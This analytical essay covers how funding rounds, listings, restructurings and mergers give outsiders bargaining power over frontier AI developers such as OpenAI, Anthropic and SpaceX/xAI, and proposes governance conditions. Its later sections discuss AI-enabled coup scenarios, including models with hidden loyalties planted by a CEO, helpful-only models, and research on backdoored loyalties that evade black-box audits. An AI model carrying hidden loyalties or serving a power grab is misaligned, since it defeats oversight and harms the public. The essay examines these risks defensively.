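# Corporate restructurings, funding rounds, stock listings and mergers as sources of outside bargaining power over frontier AI developers

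## How frontier AI developers are owned, controlled and financed

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which became part of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX in February 2026. These companies sometimes need something that only an outsider can give, such as an attorney general's agreement not to oppose a change of structure, billions of dollars from an investor, a stock exchange listing, or a competition authority's clearance for a merger. These moments are leverage points, because the outsider can refuse, delay or demand something in return. The demand is usually financial, but it can also be a condition, meaning a promise about how the company will govern itself or use its models.

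The conditions of interest here are those that would limit power concentration, in which a few people, one company or one government gains control over others that no one else can check. Advanced AI could bring this about by reducing the need for human cooperation. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power today depends on many other people, such as officials, soldiers, engineers and clerks, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to the press. If AI systems could do most of that work, whoever instructs the systems would need far fewer willing helpers. It is uncertain how far AI will replace people in this way, but if it does, it matters a good deal who can give the instructions and who can stop them.

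The developers share this worry about other people. Reuters reporters noted in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) that Anthropic has long voiced concern about AI falling into authoritarian or nefarious hands. The same worry applies to the developers' own leaders, and assessing it starts with who owns and controls the companies.

### Three kinds of control

"Control" of an AI company can mean any of three things. An economic stake is a claim on the company's profits and on its value if someone buys it. Voting control is the power to appoint and remove directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Operational control is the ability to direct the models and the computing power behind them, including deciding what a model learns to do, who may use it and whether the machines keep running.

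In a small firm with a single owner, the same person owns, controls and finances the business. Frontier AI developers have separated these roles, mostly on purpose, and even careful observers confuse them. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the for-profit OpenAI Group but appoints all of its directors, which gives it full voting control. Microsoft owns about 27%, so it has a slightly larger claim on the profits, but it appoints no directors. A scholar of nonprofit accountability concluded in Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* that the Foundation had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but the 26% is only its economic stake, and the same article acknowledges that it appoints every director. The scholar's other objection is harder to answer. In early 2026 all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so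 the Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors does little, because most of the people who hold it would have to replace themselves.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document companies file before selling shares to the public, describes two special shares that carry votes but no economic rights. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elect a majority of the board. The other gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company's strategic business partners mostly hold shares with full economic rights and almost no vote.

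SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, holds a much larger share of its votes than of its equity. Fortune (2026) reported a letter in which pension funds objected that he would have 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The company's filing put his voting power at 85.1% before the share sale, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls the Class B vote, so the pension funds concluded that he can't be removed unless he votes for it.

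Google's parent company, Alphabet, reached a milder version of this years ago. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 836 million Class B shares with ten votes each, 5,824 million Class A shares with one vote each and 5,456 million Class C shares with no votes, as of April 2026. Class B therefore makes up 6.9% of the shares but carries 58.9% of the votes. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52% of the votes, according to the shareholder resolution in investor network PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. A parallel resolution, in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, puts Mark Zuckerberg's voting power at Meta above 61%.

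Operational control is the hardest of the three to see from outside. *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, from NDTV Profit, explains that Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It can only replace directors, who could then act. Until they do, the executives direct the models. Suppliers also have some operational control, which comes without votes and doesn't show up in a list of shareholders. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. Musk, whose xAI competes with Anthropic, could therefore take away part of a rival's computing capacity within about three months. This would hurt Anthropic but probably not cripple it, because it has other suppliers.

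### Legal forms and transactions

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Directors decide how much weight to give that benefit. In practice, the PBC form does much more to protect a board that wants to put safety ahead of profit than to compel a board to do so.

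A control share is a special class of share that carries the power to appoint directors, whatever its economic value. The trust's single share in Anthropic is an example. Investors normally cannot buy control shares on the market. For example, only one of Anthropic's five classes of common stock is for sale (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

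In a funding round, a company sells a stake to selected private investors at an agreed valuation. Anthropic's last round before its listing raised $65 billion at a valuation of just under $1 trillion, according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*. Companies can also borrow through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. Anthropic used such notes, and The Tech Portal attributed the company's net loss of $104 billion over nine months mainly to a non-cash charge on them. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe the lenders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

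The terms of such financing can influence a company's structure. Investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in late 2024 on the condition that their money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit company. They used this bargaining power to loosen the nonprofit's limits on profit.

In a stock listing, a company's shares begin to trade on an exchange, usually after it has sold some of them to the public in an initial public offering (IPO). SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO in June 2026. A merger combines two companies into one. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, about ten months after xAI had taken over the social network X. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the companies were under common control each time, meaning that Musk controlled both.

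A recapitalization changes who holds which kinds of shares in a company. OpenAI completed one in October 2025, after Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's agreed not to oppose it in court, as Fortune reported.

### Why developers keep needing money

Frontier AI developers need outside investors mainly to pay for computing power. OpenAI's founders had recognized this need by 2018. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyers presented evidence that Musk had agreed at the time that it probably needed major investors in a for-profit arm to build and power its models, SFist reported. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, took $1 billion from Microsoft and had received more than $13 billion from it by 2024. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI within about two months of the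 company's recapitalization.

The sums have since grown. Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, The Tech Portal reported. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave a smaller figure, $417 billion, which is for leases. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate, the $895.4 billion in commitments equals about thirteen years of revenue.

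That comparison overstates the strain, because revenue had grown by 47% in one quarter and the payments are spread over many years. Only $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its listing brought in more. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had most of the roughly $141 billion it had raised in its history. He also expects it to need more computing power than it has contracted for. Anthropic warned investors that it might have to seek additional financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). So the company will probably return to outsiders for money, but at the end of 2026 it could choose when, which put it in a much better position to turn down conditions than if it had needed the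 money immediately.

xAI dealt with its costs by joining a company that had customers. SpaceX's AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while the Starlink satellite internet business supplied nearly 70% of the company's revenue. Starlink's income did not cover everything, since SpaceX as a whole lost $4.9 billion in 2025. But xAI no longer has to persuade outside investors of its own merits each time it needs new chips.

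Google and Meta have paid for AI largely with money from their established businesses, above all advertising. Meta can also raise outside money by borrowing. It sold $15 billion of bonds in November 2026 to fund its AI expansion, according to a headline alongside The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Bondholders receive interest but cannot vote for directors.

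### The five developers in December 2026

The table compares the five companies. Its column on each company's next need for outside consent is a judgement based on their finances and structure, since none of them publishes a list of such needs. Holders of Alphabet's Class A and Class B shares vote on all ten board seats, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

| Developer | Legal form | Who elects the board | Listed? | Next likely need for outside consent | Source |
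|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | No | Private funding rounds, then a listing in 2027 or later | Business Standard, The Standard |
| Anthropic | PBC (Delaware) | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' share has 50.1% of the vote for the rest | Yes, since late 2026 | More capital for computing, from the market or from suppliers | The Tech Portal |
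| SpaceX/xAI | Ordinary corporation (Texas) | Class B holders, in effect Musk, elect a majority; his votes also decide the remaining seats | Yes, since June 2026 | Merger clearance; perhaps more capital for AI | SpaceX |
| Google (Alphabet) | Ordinary corporation | Class A and B holders; Class B has 58.9% of the votes | Yes, since 2004 | Merger clearance | Alphabet, Alphabet |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Class A and B holders; Zuckerberg has over 61% of the votes | Yes, since 2012 | Merger clearance | PRI |

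Outsiders have the least bargaining power over Google and Meta. Both companies listed long ago and can fund themselves, and neither is controlled by a charity that an attorney general supervises. Shareholders can still put proposals to a vote, and one group has asked Meta to move to one vote per share within about seven years. According to Boardroom Alpha's summary, Meta's management replied that the existing structure supports a long-term focus and that a lead independent director and independent committees ensure oversight. The proposal cannot pass while Zuckerberg votes against it. Every outside investor's proposal failed at the 2026 annual meeting, as Barchart reported in *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*.

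Meta is still subject to some outside pressure. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the issue, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But the activists' votes had not changed Meta's position, and they had no transaction to delay.

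SpaceX and Anthropic became much more alike in how they are controlled during 2026. Both settled who would control them before they sold shares to the public, and public shareholders cannot outvote the people in charge at either company. Control is more concentrated at SpaceX, where Musk decides alone. At Anthropic, each of the continuing founders gets one vote on how to use their joint share, as Financial Express explained in *Anthropic IPO*, and the trust chooses most of the board. This is a better check than one man's judgement, but how much better is debatable, because the seven founders are a close-knit group that includes a brother and sister, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. If either company needs more capital, it can now sell shares to thousands of buyers, few of whom can negotiate with it.

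OpenAI is the only one of the five that has not yet listed. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026), and later delayed its plans. Its president, Greg Brockman, said "I think so" when asked in November whether the company would be ready in 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI has stepped up its private fundraising, where each large investor can still bargain over terms before investing.

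## How to judge whether a transaction gives outsiders bargaining power

A developer that needs outside money or permission doesn't always have to give something in return. In May 2026 Montana's attorney general and nine other attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share sales, to vet OpenAI's listing documents carefully, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about reported overlaps between chief executive Sam Altman's own investments and OpenAI's business partners. But OpenAI didn't need the attorneys general to agree to the listing, so they could only ask. A year earlier the attorneys general of California and Delaware got OpenAI to rewrite its reorganization plan because they could go to court to stop the reorganization.

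Six questions, taken in order, help to tell such cases apart:

1. Whose consent does the developer need, by law or by contract?
2. What does it lose if consent never comes, and what does each month of waiting cost?
3. Does it face a deadline that it can't move?
4. What else could it do? It might find other investors, move to another state or change the structure of the deal.
5. Would the outsider really refuse, given what a refusal would cost the outsider?
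6. Does any of the power survive once the deal has closed?

The other questions matter only if the developer needs someone's consent. The SEC, for example, can delay an offering until the company's disclosures satisfy it, but it doesn't decide whether the company is well governed. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved of the shares.

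A deadline can give outsiders bargaining power because a slow review can then have the same effect as a refusal. Stock listings usually have no deadline. When Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft listing documents in June, it said the step gave it "the option to go public", depending on market conditions. OpenAI was also free to delay its listing and raise money privately instead.

A developer's alternatives are often weaker than they sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that OpenAI's leaders considered leaving the state if it obstructed the restructuring, though a spokesperson said there were no concrete plans. Leaving would not have removed Delaware's attorney general from the process, and California would probably have contested the move.

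An investor that has to buy shares can't bargain by threatening to refuse. In the Montana letter, the ten attorneys general feared that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because the funds invest through pools that would include the company once it listed.

An investor whose bargaining power comes from withholding money loses that power once it has paid. If it pays in stages, it keeps some power as long as the contract lets it withhold a later payment. Power from a control share lasts longer. For example, Fortune (2026) pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire economic stake and still control OpenAI Group's board.

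### The most a developer should concede

Suppose an outsider threatens to refuse unless the developer accepts a condition. The developer should compare the cost of the condition with the expected cost of rejecting it:

most it should concede = (p × L) + (d × m)

Here p is the probability that a refusal stands, L is the loss if the deal fails, d is the expected delay in months and m is the cost of each month of delay. p depends on both whether the outsider would carry out the threat and whether the refusal would survive a lawsuit or a workaround. L is the loss after the developer has turned to its best alternative, so it is usually much smaller than the amount of money in the deal. If an investor withholds $10 billion and another supplies it on slightly worse terms, the developer loses only the difference in terms.

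The formula assigns the same cost to every month of delay, which is wrong when there is a deadline. Delay may cost little until the deadline passes and then cost billions. The simplest correction is to count a review that runs past the deadline as a refusal and include its probability in p.

The result is a ceiling. What the developer actually concedes also depends on the outsider's position, and a standard result in bargaining theory, due to the mathematician John Nash, shows how. Call the ceiling B, the outsider's own expected cost of refusing G, and the size of the concession t. By agreeing, the developer gains B − t and the outsider gains G + t, because it avoids the cost of refusing and also gets the concession. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two gains, which happens when they are equal:

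t = (B − G) / 2

With a ceiling of $4 billion, an outsider that loses nothing by refusing gets $2 billion. If refusing would cost it $3 billion, it gets $0.5 billion, and if refusing would cost it $4 billion or more, it gets nothing. An investor that already owns a large stake in a developer is in this weak position because blocking the deal would reduce the value of its own shares.

This version assumes that a concession is worth as much to the outsider as it costs the developer, and that both sides know the numbers and bargain equally well. Governance conditions are often worth more to the outsider than they cost the developer, which helps the outsider. If a condition is worth k times its cost to the developer, G in the formula becomes G/k. With k at 10, the outsider facing a $3 billion cost could obtain a condition that costs the developer $1.85 billion instead of $0.5 billion. So outsiders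 with modest power do best to ask for things that matter a lot to them and cost the developer little.

### OpenAI in 2025

Two groups of investors had made funding depend on OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank's own *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) documents the larger sum. SoftBank agreed on 31 March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion, and planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of that. The first $10 billion, due in April, did not depend on the restructuring. A further payment, planned for December, would be $10 billion, or up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 (early 2026 in certain circumstances). An economic waterfall is the order and proportions in which a company's profits go to its investors.

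Half of the $40 billion therefore appeared to be at stake, and Capacity, a telecoms news site, also reported that the total would fall to $20 billion. But a person who spoke to NBC Philadelphia said that SoftBank's own share would fall from $30 billion to $20 billion and the co-investors would still contribute $10 billion, so OpenAI would lose only $10 billion. This account is consistent with SoftBank's announcement, under which money from co-investors would not reduce SoftBank's own $10 billion in the case of failure.

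The evidence on the terms of OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 comes from press reports, which vary. Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* says OpenAI had two years to become a for-profit business before the money turned into debt. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) says investors could ask for their money back, and heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* adds that they could instead negotiate for a larger block of shares. These accounts are consistent if the investment was a convertible loan that investors could reclaim or renegotiate if it never converted. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* puts the interest at 9%, which would have added about $1.2 billion over two years.

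OpenAI used this dependence to argue for its restructuring. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the existing structure, and that the money OpenAI had secured was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". The lawyers had an interest in making the restructuring sound urgent, but the SoftBank announcement supports their claim about the conditions. The argument also had a drawback for OpenAI, because it revealed to the official reviewing the deal how much the company stood to lose.

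The investors had therefore partly created the attorneys general's bargaining power. Neither attorney general had to forbid anything, because a review still running in the spring of 2026 could have cost OpenAI the same SoftBank money as a lawsuit could.

The higher reading of the SoftBank clause plus the 2024 round gives $26.6 billion of dependent money. The other inputs here are illustrative assumptions. If replacing that money would cost OpenAI a quarter of the amount in worse terms and lost opportunities, L is about $6.7 billion. If a refusal by an attorney general has a 30% probability of standing, and the expected delay is four months at a cost of $0.5 billion a month, the ceiling is about $2 billion for refusal plus $2 billion for delay, or $4 billion. It rises to $6 billion if the probability is 60%, and to $10 billion if the probability stays at 30% but the loss equals the full $26.6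 billion.

The probability is the hardest input to judge. OpenAI's lawyers listed objections to the scope of California's authority and to its choice of law, and said they would not argue them while cooperation was going well. That was a polite reminder that a refusal might end up in court. SoftBank could also have waived its deadline. It had called OpenAI its most important partner and already invested billions in it, so cutting the second payment would have damaged its own investment. It had also promised $10 billion of that payment even if the restructuring failed.

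Even the lowest of these ceilings would cover the cost of a substantial condition. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that a safety committee with power to halt releases had a 10% chance each year of costing OpenAI $2 billion. The expected cost would be $200 million a year, which would take twenty years to reach $4 billion.

The SoftBank clause required a new division of profits but did not mention the nonprofit's control, which helps to explain what OpenAI did concede. In 2024 OpenAI had told investors that the nonprofit's board would lose control of the company's direction, according to CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan but still planned to remove the cap on investors' returns. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December (SoftBank, *Completion of Additional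 $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025). Keeping nonprofit control therefore seems to have been a smaller concession than OpenAI's earlier plan implied, because SoftBank, at least, paid in full anyway.

### Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic, by contrast, could have waited a year and tried again if its offering had collapsed. At its listing, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it had committed to pay within a year, and The Tech Portal put its third-quarter operating loss at only $567 million.

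Investors had also ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*, citing Bloomberg, put demand at nearly seven times the shares on offer, with roughly $500 billion of orders. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s blockbuster IPO* cautions that Anthropic has not confirmed that figure. Investors also commonly ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of an order. Taken at face value, though, the figure means Anthropic could have lost more than four-fifths of the orders and still sold every share. Anthropic had also raised both the price and the number of shares, which a company doesn't do when it is short of buyers.

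The table compares one large investor's refusal in this offering with an attorney general's refusal in OpenAI's case. The $105.4 billion is the $79.4 billion Anthropic raised by selling new shares to the public plus a $26 billion private sale to technology companies at the same price.

| | OpenAI, 2025: an attorney general refuses | Anthropic, November 2026: one investor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Money that depends on the deal | $26.6 billion | $105.4 billion |
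| Loss if the deal fails (illustrative: 25% of that money) | $6.7 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Probability that the refusal stands (illustrative) | 30% | 1% |
| Expected delay (illustrative) | 4 months | 0.1 months |
| Cost of each month (illustrative) | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Most the developer should concede | About $4.0 billion | About $0.3 billion |

The 25% loss errs in the investor's favor because Anthropic had enough cash to wait, and the 1% probability does too because the next investor in the queue would have taken the shares. Even so, the ceiling is about 0.02% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation. The ceiling for OpenAI is 1.3% of the $300 billion valuation at which SoftBank invested.

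Most of the difference comes from the assumed probability. If an outsider could have blocked Anthropic's offering as the attorneys general could block OpenAI's restructuring, with the same 30% probability and four-month delay, the ceiling would have been about $10 billion. Anthropic's ability to replace any one investor protected it more than its size did.

Computing power is harder to replace than cash. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing providers rely on outside financing, and that capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if they lose it. A lender to one of those providers may therefore have had more influence over Anthropic's plans in November than most people who bought its shares.

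### Do early moments give outsiders more power than late ones?

Investors are mostly right to act early, while a developer is poor and has few alternatives. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, invested $50 million in OpenAI at a valuation of $1 billion, when it had no clear commercial model. An investor offering $50 million at Anthropic's listing would have had no influence.

But even early on, an investor can ask for too much. Khosla told Fortune (2026) that Elon Musk had held back a pledged $1 billion while insisting on control of OpenAI, so Altman looked for money elsewhere. Khosla's own investment in OpenAI did well, and Musk later sued the company, so Khosla's account may favor OpenAI. If this account is roughly right, Musk demanded more than OpenAI would accept and got nothing, because Altman preferred taking a twentieth as much money from Khosla to giving Musk control.

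The best counterexample to the rule is OpenAI's history with the state of California. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it was small and badly needed capital. Its lawyers say it announced the change publicly and reported it to the attorney general's office, and they cite a filing from November 2020. They mention no conditions. By 2025 OpenAI had more than 500 million users and was raising tens of billions of dollars, yet the same office obtained far more from it.

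Economists call this mechanism the hold-up problem. When a company has made investments that are worth much less without a particular partner's agreement, the partner can demand better terms than it could have got beforehand. By 2025 OpenAI had built its spending plans around money that it would receive in full only if the restructuring went through. Its growth had given it more potential investors, but it still needed the attorneys general to agree to the restructuring.

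Microsoft benefited in the same way. Its early investments had given it rights that OpenAI needed to renegotiate, and *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* notes that this gave Microsoft significant leverage over the terms. Besides its stake, Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider but received a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft had strong reasons to agree, because it would have lost a great deal if OpenAI had failed, but OpenAI could not complete the deal without it.

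So as a developer grows, replaceable investors tend to lose power, while anyone whose consent is irreplaceable tends to gain it. The right to withhold that consent usually comes from an early decision. California's attorney general had authority in 2025 because OpenAI's founders had chosen to set up a charity in 2015. Founders who saw what happened to OpenAI have a reason to avoid giving anyone such a right, and none of the other four leading developers is controlled by a charity.

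An outsider can also use its bargaining power late in a transaction to protect its position in the next negotiation. OpenAI committed to stay in California as part of its negotiation with the state's attorney general, which made its threat to leave much harder to reuse.

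## Which conditions would limit the concentration of power

To find conditions that matter a lot to outsiders and burden the developer little, we need some idea of how AI would concentrate power. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It examines how a small group could seize a country using AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

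"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. AI workers loyal to a single leader could replace people who might have refused that leader's orders. Models could have secret loyalties, seeming to work normally while covertly serving a particular person. And a few people could have exclusive use of the most capable systems. These risks could compound if a chief executive with sole use of the best AI ordered it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations until an army bought a model that had it. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

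Power could also concentrate more slowly. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a later overview by Hadshar, points out that governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, because they work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation.

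Someone negotiating with a developer has five routes to concentrated power to guard against: a few leaders having exclusive use of the best systems, hidden loyalties, one person having control of a developer that no one can take away, a developer and a government acting as one, and market dominance.

### Objections to this picture

Power might stay spread out if AI proves less useful for persuasion or research than people fear, or if competition keeps good models available to everyone. Those who hold power now will also defend it. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. But in April, Anthropic released Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only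 to selected companies. In *Cut Off*, Leicht expects economic and security constraints to limit access to the best models more generally.

Some of the scenarios also depend on a leader with bad intentions. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* assumes a power-hungry chief executive and lets readers decide how dubious that is. This assumption weakens the scenario as a forecast but matters less in a negotiation, because a condition also binds the present leader's successors and anyone who buys the company. Not all developers reject the premise. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" and said that their governance deserves scrutiny. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reported Amodei's unease at how suddenly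 and accidentally power in the industry had concentrated.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that preventing a takeover by a few people could do more harm than good. Suppose that such a takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value, while a takeover by AI systems that no one controls would destroy all of it. A human takeover might prevent the AI takeover, for instance by ending a reckless race between companies. Let q be the probability that AI would take over if someone prevented the human takeover. Prevention then saves 10% of the future's value but brings a probability q of losing all of it, so it does good on balance only if q is below 10%. The commenter thought that most people who study AI risk would put the probability of an AI takeover higher than that.

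One of the three researchers replied that q is probably lower than the general risk of an AI takeover. Anyone who stages a coup with AI has to trust it with enormous power, because most humans would refuse to help supervise it. If the AI then hands that power to the plotter, its makers have probably succeeded in getting it to follow instructions, and it would probably have followed them without a coup too. The other side answered that an uncontrolled AI might go along with a human ruler while he was useful. Neither side can settle this with evidence, which is a reason to prefer conditions that reduce both risks, such as audits of a model's actual goals.

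AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* emphasizes the power that large technology firms already have. That is compatible with worrying about coups, but it is a reason to give more weight to conditions on markets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. By the same standard, a condition is worth bargaining for if it keeps a means of correction working.

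Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. A developer's voluntary policies are vulnerable to this. A condition owed to an outsider is harder to remove, because the leader needs the outsider's agreement.

### Exclusive use and hidden loyalties

Outsiders can object to a few people's private use of a powerful system only if they know about it. A disclosure condition would require the developer to report regularly on what its most capable internal models can do, how much computing power they use, and who may use them without the normal safeguards. Helpful-only models, which follow any instruction, need particular attention. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant asked why developers train them at all. The reply was that developers could plausibly manage without them except for particular tests, and could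 delete the models used in those tests afterwards.

If only one ministry receives the disclosures, it gains an advantage over the rest of government. 80,000 Hours suggests giving several trusted parties, such as Congress and auditors, access to the models themselves when a wide release would be dangerous.

The condition should give auditors looking for hidden loyalties the training data and a record of who changed it, as well as the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in small models and found that outside testing rarely detected it, while a check of the training data identified the tampered examples. Even then, a developer whose AI is much better than its auditors' could probably hide a lot.

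Protection for whistleblowers costs less. The developer names an outside body to which employees may take their concerns, gives up any secrecy agreement that would stop them, and promises not to retaliate. The deterrent depends on how many people know what is going on. If each of n insiders independently has a probability r of reporting a plot, the probability that nobody reports it is:

probability of silence = (1 − r)ⁿ

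If protection raises r from 10% to 30%, the probability of silence falls from 12% to less than 0.1% with twenty insiders, but only from 73% to 34% with three. Protection therefore loses much of its value as AI replaces staff, which is also when exclusive use becomes most dangerous. A developer could offset some of this by agreeing to always give a minimum number of people from different teams access to the records of how it uses its best models.

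### A leader whom no one can remove

Conditions on appointments would give a body with no financial stake in the company, and no personal tie to its chief executive, the power to choose and dismiss directors. This would prevent an arrangement like the one at SpaceX, where nobody can dismiss Elon Musk without his own votes. The body needs its own information and lawyers, and members whom the company's directors can't replace. OpenAI's overlapping boards lack this independence.

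Formal power can also fail when someone tries to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. If AI systems had been doing the staff's work, the outcome might have depended on who could still instruct the systems. A careful condition would therefore require that a dismissed chief executive lose access to the models at once, and that the people who administer access answer to the board.

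An expiry date turns founders' special shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period, or when the founders leave or sell most of their stake. Founders give up nothing on the day they agree to this, so it is easier to negotiate. The shareholders who want one vote per share at Meta would allow about seven years. That could be too late if AI can do most human work within the next few years, as several heads of AI companies expect, according to 80,000 Hours. The expiry could instead depend on an event, such as the developer's own AI doing most of the developer's research, though the parties would then argue about whether the event had happened.

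When founder control ends, control passes to whoever holds enough ordinary shares, and that may be no improvement. A notice and veto clause addresses this by requiring the developer to tell a named outsider before anyone acquires the power to appoint most of its directors, and by letting the outsider block the acquisition. Without such a clause, a buyer could take over the developer and dismantle its other commitments. The clause also has to cover the models and the people who build them, because a rival could license the models and hire the staff without buying any shares. It doesn't help if the same person stays in control throughout, as Musk did when SpaceX took over xAI.

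### Governments and dominant companies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments under American leadership. It acknowledges that this could reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. *AI-enabled coups* includes a short fictional scenario about a similar centralized project, in which the director appointed by the US government makes the AI loyal to himself and then uses it against the president.

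Events in June 2026 were a milder example of what governments can do. Amazon told White House officials about a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The White House barred all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdrew them entirely because the rule was too complex to follow. Anthropic had recently clashed publicly with the government over military use of its models, and the Stimson Center notes that the episode added to suspicions of a political motive. A commenter on *The policy surrounding Mythos* would be surprised if the US government let a developer keep far better models secret without demanding privileged access and some control.

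Conditions can make it harder for a developer and a government to merge their interests. The developer could promise not to reserve its best models for one agency, to give the legislature the same information it gives the executive, and to train models for government use to obey the law over any particular official. But as 80,000 Hours acknowledges, adding government oversight makes a power grab by a company harder and a power grab by officials easier. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* suggested that leaders who fear a coup may install their own allies to supervise the developers.

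Conditions meant to prevent market dominance should limit exclusive supply. Developers already consider competition when choosing whom to serve. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticizes Anthropic for restricting the use of Fable 5 to build competing models. Tunguz's *The Great Segmentation* reports that OpenAI cut off the coding company Cursor after SpaceX bought it, citing earlier breaches of contract. A condition could require a developer to serve comparable customers, including rivals, on the same published terms, with exceptions only for security reasons that an outsider can review. It could also stop a developer from buying a supplier's entire chip output.

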